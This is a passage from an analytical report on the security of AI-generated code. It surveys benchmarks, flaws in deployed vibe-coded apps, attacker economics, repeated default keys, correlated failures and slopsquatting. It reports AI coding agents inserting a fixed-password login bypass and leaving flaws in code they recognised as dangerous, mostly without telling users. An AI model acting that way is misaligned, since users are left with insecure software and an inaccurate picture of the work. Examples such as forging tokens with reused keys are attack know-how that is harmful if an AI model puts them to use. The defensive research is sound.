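Every task in the benchmark comes from a place where a vulnerability had already occurred. Most code doesn't, so the result doesn't mean that three quarters of all generated programs are insecure. The reminder script, for example, mostly compares dates and fills in names, and hardly any of its sixty lines could let an attacker do anything. When Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in 2021, they found about 40% of its completions vulnerable. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) points out that Pearce and colleagues had also picked situations where a known type of flaw was likely.

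Wu and colleagues also favoured hard cases. They ranked the 536 eligible public vulnerabilities by a difficulty score:

*D* = (*f* + *l* + *r*) / 3

Here *f* is the vulnerability's percentile rank by the number of files its fix changed, *l* its rank by the number of lines changed, and *r* its rank by the size of the project. They took the highest-scoring vulnerabilities in each language and made sure every type of flaw was represented. For the final selection, the professionals gave priority to the types they considered most severe in each language. A flaw with an easy one-line fix in a small program, which may be the most common kind in one-off code, was less likely to be selected.

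In other ways, the benchmark could overstate how secure generated code is. Its security tests check for the vulnerability that the original program had, so code that passes them may have a different one. The rate also applies to a single risky place, whereas an online application can have dozens. If a program has five such places and a model handles each correctly 80% of the time, it would get all five right in about 33% of programs (0.8⁵), assuming the mistakes are independent. A script with no such places would not have these flaws, whichever model wrote it.

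### Veracode's tests

The 73% comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. Its tests have run since 2025 and are probably the most widely quoted. They require much less code than the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, usually just the missing part of a short function. *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (Veracode, 2025) describes 80 tasks, each of which can be completed securely or insecurely. The tasks cover four languages and four types of flaw, and the instructions do not mention security. Veracode then checks the answers with its own static analysis, which searches the code for known patterns of flaws without running it. A pass means that the scanner didn't find the flaw, so code can pass without doing what the task asked.

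In July, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% a year earlier, although nearly all the code now compiled. The best of the 11 new models, GPT-5.5, scored 68%. Pass rates varied widely by type of vulnerability. Models passed 87% of the tasks on cryptography and 83% of those on SQL injection. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers, and 12% on log injection, where a visitor's text can add false entries to a program's log.

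The two tests give different results on which flaws are hard to prevent. The models in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* scored 19% on SQL injection, far below Veracode's 83%, but 32% on cross-site scripting, about twice Veracode's figure. Preventing SQL injection in a short function usually takes one standard technique. That technique may have been harder to apply in the benchmark's eight cases, which come from larger programs whose developers had failed to prevent the flaw. But eight cases is a small sample, and part of the difference may arise because one test attacks the program and the other scans its code.

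Veracode's newest results include newer models than the other tests. Veracode (2026) announced on 29 October that the average score had reached 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%, only one point above the 72% that GPT-5 Mini had reached a year before (Veracode, 2025). The announcement called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%, which is lower than GPT-5 Mini's score.

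The average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a blog post by a user of Claude Opus 5.5, checked the arithmetic. The figure for cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%, and the other three types changed by less than one point. If all four types count equally, these changes account for about one point of the six-point rise. The simple average of the four October figures is about 50%, not 62%, and the July figures have the same problem. Veracode may weight the tasks in a way that explains this, but it hasn't published the weights. It also tested 18 models in October, up from 11, so some of the rise may come from the change of models.

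The vulnerability types that lower Veracode's average are mostly a danger to programs that take input from strangers, like the online applications in the third of the four cases. Log injection wouldn't matter much in a script that only its owner runs, because only the owner could forge the log entries. Cross-site scripting requires a web page that someone else views.

### Applications on the open internet

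Tests with set tasks can't show what people put online. Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or of Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a conversation. They kept those in which an AI tool had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web. Of the web applications, 984 had a working public address, and they chose 200 of those at random.

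The researchers examined each application with two coding agents and two sets of security instructions, which produced four reports per application and a total of 11,150 possible vulnerabilities. Removing duplicates and flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125. Another agent then traced whether an attacker's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently checked each remaining flaw and counted it only if both judged it exploitable.

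This left 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications (91.0%). The researchers rated about two thirds of them high or critical. The median affected application had six. To check for missed flaws, two outside specialists examined 20 of the applications without seeing the results, and they found none.

Broken access control, which includes the invoice page's missing rule, affected 64% of the applications. Injection affected 54%, and login problems affected 51.5%. In 55.5% of the vulnerabilities, the agent had left out a protection that the user had probably never asked for. Others came from shortcuts that nobody later fixed. One application let in anybody who typed a registered email address, with a comment in its code to add the password check later. In another, the agent had bypassed a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password.

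According to the Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a scan of more than 1,400 vibe-coded applications by the security firm Escape.tech gave a lower figure, with security issues in 65% of them. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because an "issue" need not be an exploitable vulnerability and the firm may not have had the source code.

Deng and colleagues also tested how easily the same flaws would return. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature. With a short, non-expert request, GPT-5.6-Terra reintroduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs. The stronger GPT-5.6-Sol did no better, at 26.2%. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code that worked but failed the security tests on 64% of tasks. Both experiments started from places where a flaw had occurred, so much of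 the difference probably comes from how hard the cases were. Some flaws in the real applications may have been due to chance, since three identical runs didn't all give the same result in 22% of the combinations of task and setting.

The wording of the request again made a large difference. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the rate to 11.0%, and giving the agent a ready-made set of security instructions cut it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its changes barely helped (23.8%). A detailed request with technical instructions, like one a professional might write, raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less judgment. In about a fifth of the runs that produced the flaw, the agent recognised the danger but left the flaw in, often with a warning or a comment.

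### Two exposures

Deng and colleagues describe two incidents, both of which resemble the invoice page. In the first, sites built with Lovable stored user data in databases with inadequate row-level security, the rules for which rows of a table each person may read. Anyone could retrieve other people's data without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2025-48757, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Lovable has millions of users.

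The researchers found the second incident themselves, on a healthcare provider's platform. Missing access checks exposed a large amount of customer information, and a separate flaw let an attacker run commands on the server and take full control of it. The researchers do not say that anyone stole the data. In both incidents, outsiders could discover the problem because the applications were online.

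### Public vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Researchers can also look for harm by tracing published security advisories back to AI-written code. *Vibe Security Radar*, from the Georgia Tech security lab SSLab, lists 78 such cases between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical. The lab scanned 46,831 advisories to find them. For each advisory with a public fix, its software identifies the commit that introduced the flaw and looks for a sign of an AI tool, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. The lab then uses a language model to assess whether that commit caused the flaw.

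The lab's count of 78 among 46,831 advisories probably understates the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused, because the lab could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories and many AI tools leave no sign in the code's history. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* quotes Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, who estimates the true number at five to ten times the count. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely vibe-coded. The lab could confirm AI's role in only about 20 of them because most traces of AI were gone.

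The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. AI tools may have been writing more flawed code, but the count would also rise if people used them for more code or if more tools left signatures on their work. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* says Claude Code and GitHub Copilot have high numbers in the list because they leave the clearest signatures.

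### What the samples leave out

None of these samples includes programs that stay private. Vibe Security Radar cannot cover closed-source code or flaws without a public fix. Deng and colleagues could study only applications whose owners had put the code on GitHub and the program online. They also excluded projects with fewer than 500 lines, five files or ten commits, so the reminder script would not have qualified. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* asks models to rebuild parts of established software rather than write small personal tools.

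Private programs could be more or less secure than published ones. Many are short, and the smallest applications in Deng and colleagues' sample, those with up to 5,000 lines, had about two vulnerabilities each, compared with twelve in the largest. But the small ones had almost four times as many per thousand lines. The sample included only 15 of them, and even those were much longer than most scripts. People who publish their code may also take more care than people who expect nobody to read it.

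### Comparisons with human-written code

None of these tests had people write the same programs as the models, so they can't show whether generated code is less secure than human code. The original programs in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* can't serve as a baseline, because they were selected so that every vulnerable version fails the security tests and every fixed version passes. A fair comparison would need programmers who had never seen the originals to do the same tasks.

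Deng and colleagues present their results next to figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks flaws in web applications. Broken access control affected 64% of the vibe-coded applications and 3.7% of those in OWASP's data. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because the two datasets differ greatly in what they cover and how people looked for flaws. Running four AI audits on every application and trying to exploit what they find would probably reveal many flaws in human-written software too.

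The only direct comparison here is of leaked passwords and access keys. The Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform cites a 2026 report by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks. In public code on GitHub, 3.2% of commits made with AI help exposed a password or key, against a baseline of 1.5%. The AI tools may not be the whole cause, because the people who use them may be less experienced or work on projects that need more keys. The figures also cover only one kind of mistake, and a key left in a private script isn't exposed in the same way unless somebody later shares the file.

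## Whether having only one user protects a program

A vulnerability does no harm until somebody exploits it, and attackers may never bother with a program that only one office runs. Bruce Schneier counts this as an advantage for defenders in his April 2026 essay on instant software, published on Schneier on Security. Cal Evans, a web developer who moved almost all of his WordPress sites to a program he built for himself, argues the same from experience.

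### Attacks that need a familiar target

WordPress runs a large share of the world's websites. When someone publishes a flaw in it, Evans writes, a script that exploits the flaw appears on GitHub within hours. The script looks for signs of WordPress, such as a folder called `/wp-content/`, and then sends a specific request to the flawed code. A site with its own code has neither the folder nor that flaw, so the script gets a "not found" error and whoever is running it has no next step.

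Evans distinguishes this from "security through obscurity", which means hiding a weakness and hoping nobody finds it. Renaming the login page of a WordPress site leaves the vulnerable code in place, whereas a site with its own code doesn't contain the code that a WordPress exploit targets. Evans says attacks of this kind are the overwhelming majority of those that reach a small site, but gives no figures.

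Schneier's argument is about finding new flaws. An attacker usually has no code to analyse, and a flaw doesn't last long if the owner deletes the program after use. Schneier expects AI to become good at finding flaws in commercial software without the source code, but it would still need a copy of the shipped product. Outsiders have no copy of a one-off program, so they can only send requests to it while it runs and study the replies. Evans describes this as slower, noisier and more likely to set off an alarm.

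### An attacker's return

Both authors also make an economic argument, that attackers do best when they can spread the cost of one discovery over many victims. Neither writes it as a formula, but it comes to this:

*R* = *N* × *p* × *v* − *c*

*R* is the attacker's return, *N* the number of targets that share the flaw, *p* the chance that the attack works on any one of them, *v* the value of each success to the attacker, and *c* the total cost of finding the flaw and using it.

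The table compares a WordPress plug-in on 200,000 sites with the invoice page. All the numbers are invented. The attacker gets more from the invoice page than from an average WordPress site because the page holds real bills, which help the attacker send customers a convincing demand for payment to a different bank account.

| Target | Who looks for the flaw | *N* | *p* | *v* | *c* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
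| Plug-in | A skilled person | 200,000 | 5% | $2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Invoice page | A skilled person | 1 | 50% | $200 | $2,000 | −$1,900 |
| Plug-in | An AI agent | 200,000 | 5% | $2 | $100 | $19,900 |
| Invoice page | An AI agent | 1 | 50% | $200 | $20 | $80 |

When a skilled person has to do the work, the invoice page is safe because attacking it loses money. If AI makes the work a hundred times cheaper, the attack makes a small profit. An attacker breaks even when *c* equals *N* × *p* × *v*, which is $100 here.

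Evans replies to this objection that cheap AI research threatens shared code much more, because the payoff grows with the number of installations. His own site has "an audience of one", so he sees no reason for an attacker to choose it over a target that pays a million times better. In the example, the plug-in is also the more profitable target, returning a profit of $199 per dollar spent, compared with $4 for the invoice page.

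But the order protects the invoice page only if attackers run out of time or money before they reach it. An attacker with enough computing power can attack both. Popular targets also attract rival attackers and get patched, which lowers *p*, while nobody patches the invoice page. Evans's argument shows that shared code is the better target, but the owner of a one-off program needs to know whether that program is still worth attacking.

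The value *v* also varies widely. A clinic's booking system holds health records that somebody might pay to keep private. A former employee with a grudge may not care about money.

A program with only one user also costs more per user to defend. Schneier hopes that defenders will share what their AI tools find, so that one discovery protects everyone with the affected software. A $10,000 review of the plug-in would cost its 200,000 sites five cents each, whereas the worker would have to pay the full price of any review of the invoice page. Schneier thinks the greater diversity of code still favours the defender overall.

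That may be true for society but still not help the worker much. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, noted that some animals produce huge numbers of young and leave their survival to chance, while birds have a few and guard them. He thought computer infrastructure was more like the birds, so protecting what already existed mattered even more than diversity. One-off programs are more like the animals with many young. Their variety keeps a single attack from compromising them all, but any one of them may still be easy to attack.

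### Limits that both authors accept

Schneier calls his essay optimistic and lists several unknowns, including how much better AI will get at writing secure code. In April he thought instant software was "generally filled with vulnerabilities". He worries about programs that stay online for years and about those that people upload to shared tool libraries, where attackers can download and study them. He also expects attackers who can't get in through the software to target its users with stolen passwords and deception.

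Evans concedes that unique code can still have flaws that other programs share. SQL injection, for example, works the same way no matter who or what wrote the program. Free tools such as sqlmap test for it automatically and require no prior information about the program.

The code may not stay private, either. Evans lists ways it can leak without anybody breaking in. A developer can upload, along with the site, the hidden `.git` folder that contains the project's whole history, or leave behind a backup of the file that holds the site's passwords. Detailed error messages can reveal parts of the code to any visitor. Evans admits to making at least one of these mistakes and advises building as if the code will leak.

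He gives the invoice page's flaw, which shows one customer's bill to another, as his example of what custom code most often gets wrong. He thinks no scanner will catch this flaw, because the rule about who owns which invoice exists only in that program's database. An attacker can find it without a scanner or access to the code.

Evans also calls his own site "the easy case". It consists of finished pages, with no logins, uploads or input from visitors. Much of the benefit he describes probably comes from removing those features rather than from having a program nobody else uses. A standard tool that produced the same kind of pages would have removed them too.

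### Predicting hidden flaws from visible features

An attacker cares how many programs the same attack works on. The example sets *N* to one for the invoice page because only one copy of the program exists, but if a model makes the same mistake in a thousand separate programs, *N* could be close to a thousand.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's mistakes repeat often enough for an attacker to guess them. An outsider can't read an online application's code but can see its features, such as a login page, a search box or a file download. If the model tends to build each feature the same way, an attacker may be able to infer the flaws in the code from the features.

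The attacker begins by having the model write a set of web applications and running two static-analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, on the code. Each finding belongs to a rule, such as "path injection" (the flaw that lets a file name lead out of its folder). The attacker assigns each finding to one of 59 things a visitor can do, such as logging in or paying, and counts how often each rule turns up with each feature. The rules for a feature are then ranked by a score:

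score = log( *P*(rule | feature) / *P*(rule) ) − log(1 + 0.8 × *U*)

*P*(rule | feature) is the rule's share of the findings for that feature, with a small correction for low counts, and *P*(rule) is its share of all findings. If path injection made up half the findings for file downloads but only a tenth of all findings, the ratio would be 5. *U* is the number of features that the rule already appears under, so the last term keeps a few very common rules from filling the table. The table omits combinations seen fewer than three times.

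The attacker then visits a real application, notes its features and looks them up in the table. The table lists path injection under file downloads for four of the six models in the study, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2. An attacker who saw that customers could download invoices would know to try `../` early on.

Kordonsky and colleagues generated 1,050 programs, 900 of them from a benchmark of fairly large web applications in five categories, such as online shops and dashboards. For each model, they put 125 applications into the table (five requests per category, each in five wordings) and tested it on 25 applications from different requests.

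With CodeQL, the table "succeeded" on 69.4% of the test applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of rules picked at random. With Semgrep, the rates were 72.5% and 20.3%. When the researchers built the table without any applications from the target's category, its success rate for individual models ranged from 57% to 86%.

In these figures, success means that at least one rule on the attacker's list matched something the scanner had flagged in the hidden code, not that the attacker broke in. The list had about five entries with CodeQL and eight with Semgrep. Most entries were wrong for most models. On average, 54% matched for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on this measure, and 36% for GPT-5.2, the next best. A person who checked a sample of the scanner findings judged 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's to be genuine. The researchers seem to have left out applications in which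 the scanner found nothing, because the margins of error around the success rates fit samples of 98 and 120 applications rather than the full 150.

Some of the predictions are also rather obvious. For example, a missing limit on repeated requests, which lets an attacker keep guessing passwords, appears under many features. The researchers removed the three most frequent rules to check whether a few common ones explained the result. The success rate with Semgrep was still 63.6%, compared with 18.3% for random guessing.

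The researchers also looked up each application in a table made for a model that hadn't written it. The share of Semgrep findings that the table predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points on average, so the findings do depend partly on the model. They describe this as a 1.36-fold drop, which implies a fall from about 62% to about 46%. The table still predicted most of what it had before, so an attacker wouldn't need to be sure which model wrote a program.

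An individual flaw is much less predictable than the general pattern. Depending on the model, only 12% to 36% of the combinations of feature and flaw appeared in more than one of the five applications made from different wordings of the same request. For every model, a combination was more likely to appear in another category (42% to 59%) than in a second program of its own category (28% to 46%). The researchers take this gap as evidence of tendencies specific to the model rather than to a type of application. But the four other categories together contain far more programs that could contain a match, which may explain some of the gap.

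The whole study cost only $419.40, and the tables stopped improving after about 20 applications. So *c* in the formula is small, and the attacker can use one table on every application that the model has written.

The researchers tried the method on one complete application, a matrimonial website written by Grok, which they ran themselves. The table led them to the search and login features. They confirmed that the login page accepted repeated attempts without slowing them down, and that a search term of about 30 characters could keep the program busy for 6.7 seconds, enough to make the site unusable. They also tried to get past the login, but the result was inconclusive because the database wasn't running. The method had fewer recognisable features to use in a second benchmark of smaller applications, which averaged 2.5 instead of 8.6, and it would have none in a session script that no stranger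 can reach.

### Repeated keys and passwords

Attackers can exploit some repeated mistakes without having to guess at code they can't see. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) describes 20,656 applications that a company researcher generated with several models, using varied themes and technologies. Many contained passwords and secret keys that the model had made up, and the same ones kept recurring. The text `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of the applications, or 5.7%. Each model also had its own secrets that it often repeated, such as `supersecretjwt` for GPT-5.

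Such a key can be enough to take over an application. When a user logs in, many websites send the browser a token, a short text that identifies the user and their role. The site signs the token with its secret key and later checks the signature to make sure nobody has changed the text. Anyone who knows the key can create a token with a valid signature. In a restaurant ordering application written by GPT-5, the researcher logged in as a customer, changed the role in the token from "customer" to "admin", signed it with `supersecretjwt`, and got access to the page that manages orders and the menu.

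The models also reused ready-made accounts, such as `admin@example.com` with the password `password`, and common addresses for the login page, such as `/api/login`. An attacker can therefore write a script like the one Evans describes for WordPress, but have it look for details that models often reuse instead of a product's files. Suppose the script tries 10,000 generated applications and 1% of them still use a key on its list. At $200 each, those 100 applications are worth $20,000, about as much as the plug-in in the earlier example, even though no two of the programs are the same.

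Invicti has an interest in the finding because it sells a security scanner and has added automatic checks for these keys, accounts and addresses. However, it has published the applications so that others can examine them. Nobody had deployed the applications, and a careful owner would change the keys before doing so. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better keys.

The results are more reassuring for SQL injection and similar classic flaws, which the researcher found far less often than expected. The researcher also checked a few dozen of the most serious static-analysis alerts by hand and judged only a handful to be real. The share of real alerts was much higher in Kordonsky and colleagues' sample, but the two teams used different applications and perhaps different standards. If Invicti's result is more typical, a match with a scanner finding is even weaker evidence that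 an attacker could get in.

### Similar flaws in office scripts

Kahn and Hastings (2026) studied programs closer to the reminder script in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three scripts: one that collects product prices from a web page, one that emails everyone on a list, and one that sorts new files into folders. They then asked Claude Code to review each of the nine resulting scripts for common vulnerabilities and to list no more than five.

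The reviewer was asked for up to five problems per script and reported exactly five for each of the nine scripts, 45 in total. Because it reached the limit every time, the count is a poor measure of how many flaws there were. It may also have included weaker findings to reach five. The findings included unused code and a script that didn't give up on a slow website, which aren't vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

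After Claude Code merged the duplicates, 17 types of flaw remained. Nine appeared in code from all three chatbots, and 14 in code from at least two. Which flaws the chatbots shared depended on the task. All three email scripts, for instance, inserted names from the list into the message in a way that could let a specially written name change the message. A customer who supplied such a name might be able to change the reminder script's message in the same way.

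Part of this agreement comes from how the study worked. The request for the price script said that the user would supply the web address, and Claude Code, the AI reviewer, then reported in all three cases that the script would fetch any address. On the worker's own computer, the script is meant to do that. Claude Code was also the only reviewer, so some of the overlap may reflect what it tends to report. Nobody checked the findings by hand, each chatbot wrote each script only once, and the ChatGPT model was GPT-4o, which is now old.

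Attackers can exploit a flaw shared by many scripts even if they can't reach those scripts directly. An attacker who doesn't know which offices use such scripts could still enter the same specially written name in hundreds of companies' order forms. Most attempts would fail, but each would take almost no effort.

### Whether separately written programs fail together

Engineers studied this question long before AI wrote code because it matters for N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently, so that two of them are rarely wrong about the same input. Knight and Leveson tested for this independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had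 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, a pattern known as correlated failure, even though the students hadn't communicated.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 preliminary tests and were then run on the million inputs, and 27 of these programs never failed.

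To calculate how many shared failures chance would produce, let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which program *i* fails. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₄₈)

and the chance *P*₁ that exactly one fails follows in a similar way. Two or more should then fail together on about 1,000,000 × (1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁) inputs. For these programs that comes to about 115, and the actual number was 429.

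One geometric mistake caused most of the overlap. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain a long, thin triangle. Using different programming languages didn't prevent the overlap. Among pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

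Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three on 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173, which means much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks: 224 programming-contest problems, with twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivered:

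effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability alone)

An effectiveness of 1 would mean that voting did as well as it would if the programs failed independently. Groups of three programs reached 0.43 and groups of five reached 0.44. The share of problems solved without any error rose from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness was only 0.27 for groups of three and 0.24 for groups of five.

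Asking for unconventional solutions in one of the prompts barely changed how often programs failed together. Even programs that seemed to fail differently often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of those patterns came from the same wrong approach. The twelve models didn't include the largest ones available, and the stronger models in the study had less in common with the others.

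A third study found more favourable results for diversity. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, paired programs for three contest problems and counted a failure only when both programs in a pair were wrong. For one problem, they compared groups whose programs failed on an average of one input in 10,000. Pairs of human-written programs were 168 times as reliable as single programs, pairs of AI-written programs about 3,300 times, and mixed pairs about 6,300 times. If the programs had failed independently, pairs would have been about 10,000 times as reliable. For another problem, human pairs did better than AI pairs in the most reliable groups. How much programs' failures overlap thus depends heavily on the task and on whether all the programs come from models.

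All three studies of AI-written programs show that writing programs separately doesn't make their mistakes independent. But the studies measure functional errors, meaning wrong answers to ordinary or difficult inputs, rather than security flaws, so they don't show how often an attack on one program would work on another.

The *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, described in the previous section, allows a rough check of whether different models' security failures overlap. If its six models had failed independently at the rates it reports, all six would have failed on about 107 of the 450 tasks. Instead, all six failed on 252. This count includes code that didn't work at all. Some tasks were also harder than others, which makes models fail together even if they have no habits in common, but an attacker benefits from the overlap whatever the reason for it.

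### Which attacks uniqueness stops

| Attack | Does it help that nobody else runs the program? |
|---|---|
| A ready-made exploit for a named product | Yes, unless the program includes that product as a dependency |
| Reading the code to look for flaws | Yes, as long as the code stays private |
| A general scan for common flaws, such as SQL injection | No |
| Trying the keys and passwords that models often choose | No |
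| Guessing likely flaws from the program's features | Only where the model departed from its usual habits |
| Sending an AI agent to study this one program | Only while that costs more than the result is worth |
| An attack by a colleague, customer or former employee | No, because they chose the target for other reasons |

Having only one user protects code most when the code replaces an open-source package. An attacker with an exploit for the package can no longer use it against that program and, with the invented numbers, would lose one target among thousands. The protection is weaker if the larger program's source code is public, because anyone can then read the replacement.

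Session scripts and private office tools are protected more by the fact that strangers can't send them input directly than by the fact that nobody else has a copy. If a thousand offices ran the same reminder script, most of the copies would still be hard for an attacker to reach.

Being unique protects the online application least, although Evans's argument is most tempting there. Scripts written for WordPress won't work on it, but anyone can reach it, see its features, and run a general scanner against it or try a list of common keys. As these attacks take less effort, more small applications will be worth attacking.

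## Risks that enter through the model, nearby code and packages

An attacker can also compromise a one-off program without finding it, by tampering with something that goes into it. The worker's invoice page, for example, depends on other people's work even though nobody else runs it. Flaws can enter the same way by accident.

| What goes in | How it reaches the program | In the invoice example |
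|---|---|---|
| Code already in the folder | The agent reads it and copies its approach | The line that opens an invoice by its file name |
| Packages | The agent chooses a name and version and downloads the package | The package that reads the spreadsheet |
| Documents and web pages | The agent reads them while working and may follow instructions in them | The package's installation guide |
| The model | Its training shapes all the code it writes | The model inside the coding agent |

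### Nearby code

The invoice page got one of its flaws from the reminder script, where the same line was nearly harmless. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents pick up flaws from existing code by giving them identical tasks and changing only how secure that code was.

In one experiment, an agent had to write a small web application in a folder that already held up to five finished ones, none of which it needed for the task. The researchers had prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application, and both versions worked. There were 96 tasks (24 applications, each in four programming frameworks). An attempt succeeded only if the new application passed its functional tests and withstood a set of attacks.

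The other experiment used five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg, and 20 places in them that had once contained a memory-safety flaw. The researchers removed the code at each place and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either had the necessary safety check or lacked it. In a task from OpenSC, a program for smart cards, GPT-5.6 Sol read a similar function in another file and included the check when that function had it, but left it out when the function didn't.

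For the web applications, the average success rate was 3.4 percentage points lower beside insecure code than in an empty folder and 4.4 points higher beside secure code, a gap of 7.8 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between secure and insecure nearby code averaged 35.4 points across five models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with 91% of attempts secure beside secure code and 42% beside insecure code.

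Sun and colleagues think the gap was larger in the C and C++ projects because the agents couldn't do the task without reading the surrounding code. The researchers also picked places with similar code elsewhere in the project, so the 35-point gap is probably larger than it would be on a typical task. An attempt in these projects counted as secure if the project compiled and one known attack failed, a looser standard than the one for the web applications.

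Adding a sentence to the request changed the size of the gap but never closed it.

| Extra instruction | Gap in the C and C++ projects |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Avoid bringing in bugs from existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

Many developers would consider the style instruction good practice. Compared with that instruction, the warning about bugs reduced the harm from insecure nearby code in the web applications, but it also reduced the benefit from secure nearby code. The agents therefore seem to have relied less on all existing code instead of picking out the bad parts. A general reminder about security improved the code even in an empty folder, but all three agents tested still did worse beside insecure code.

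The agents could often recognise the flaw when asked about it afterwards, but they seldom mentioned it otherwise. Sun and colleagues took flawed C and C++ code from three of the agents and asked each whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. The agents named the right flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their answers. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in its final message in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

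A review step would therefore probably catch many of these flaws. But the researchers asked only about code they knew was flawed, so the 69.9% doesn't measure how often an agent would report bugs in code that has none.

### A survey that found little copying

Wu, Li and colleagues (December 2025) had come to nearly the opposite conclusion in their survey paper *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), that models resist copying a flaw from a single example. They tested six models using 200 C and C++ functions that had known flaws. They showed each model either the flawed function or the corrected one and asked for a new function in the same style. The new function had the flaw in 48.7% of cases after a flawed example and 45.4% after a corrected one, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the models.

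Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks the researchers set. The survey's main prompt requested a function that solved a different problem in a different field, so the mistake in the example often didn't apply to the new function. Sun and colleagues tested something similar by filling the folder with applications whose types of flaw didn't apply to the new application. The effect on security was small, and its direction varied by agent. In their main experiments, by contrast, the agent's new code needed the same protection as the code beside it.

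The two studies also measured flaws differently. Sun and colleagues attacked the finished programs, whereas the survey used a language model to judge whether the flaw was present. That judge found a specific type of flaw in 45% of functions written after a secure example. Many of these were probably false alarms, which would hide part of any real difference. The survey also tested older models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and gave each one function instead of letting it explore a project.

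The studies' results differ less than their conclusions. All six models in the survey produced slightly more flaws after a flawed example, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, but 200 functions are too few to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. Sun and colleagues' evidence is stronger. It applies most to tools that grow over time, because an agent adding a web page to last month's script has nearby code to copy, while an agent writing a session script in an empty folder has none.

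### Invented package names

Models sometimes invent plausible names for packages that don't exist. Anyone with an email address can publish under an unused name on npm or on PyPI, the registry for Python packages. An attacker can therefore register a name that models tend to invent and wait for an agent to install the package, an attack security researchers call slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from late 2025 and early 2026. Depending on the model, from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages mentioned did not exist. An earlier study with the same questions found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, was close to the commercial ones at 4.8%.

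Small models that people can run on their own computers do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model invented 12.6% of the Python packages it named, and a 1.3-billion-parameter one invented 35.6%.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to be trying this. Of 2,282 invented names, somebody registered 25, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep the names away from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware, which the registries later removed.

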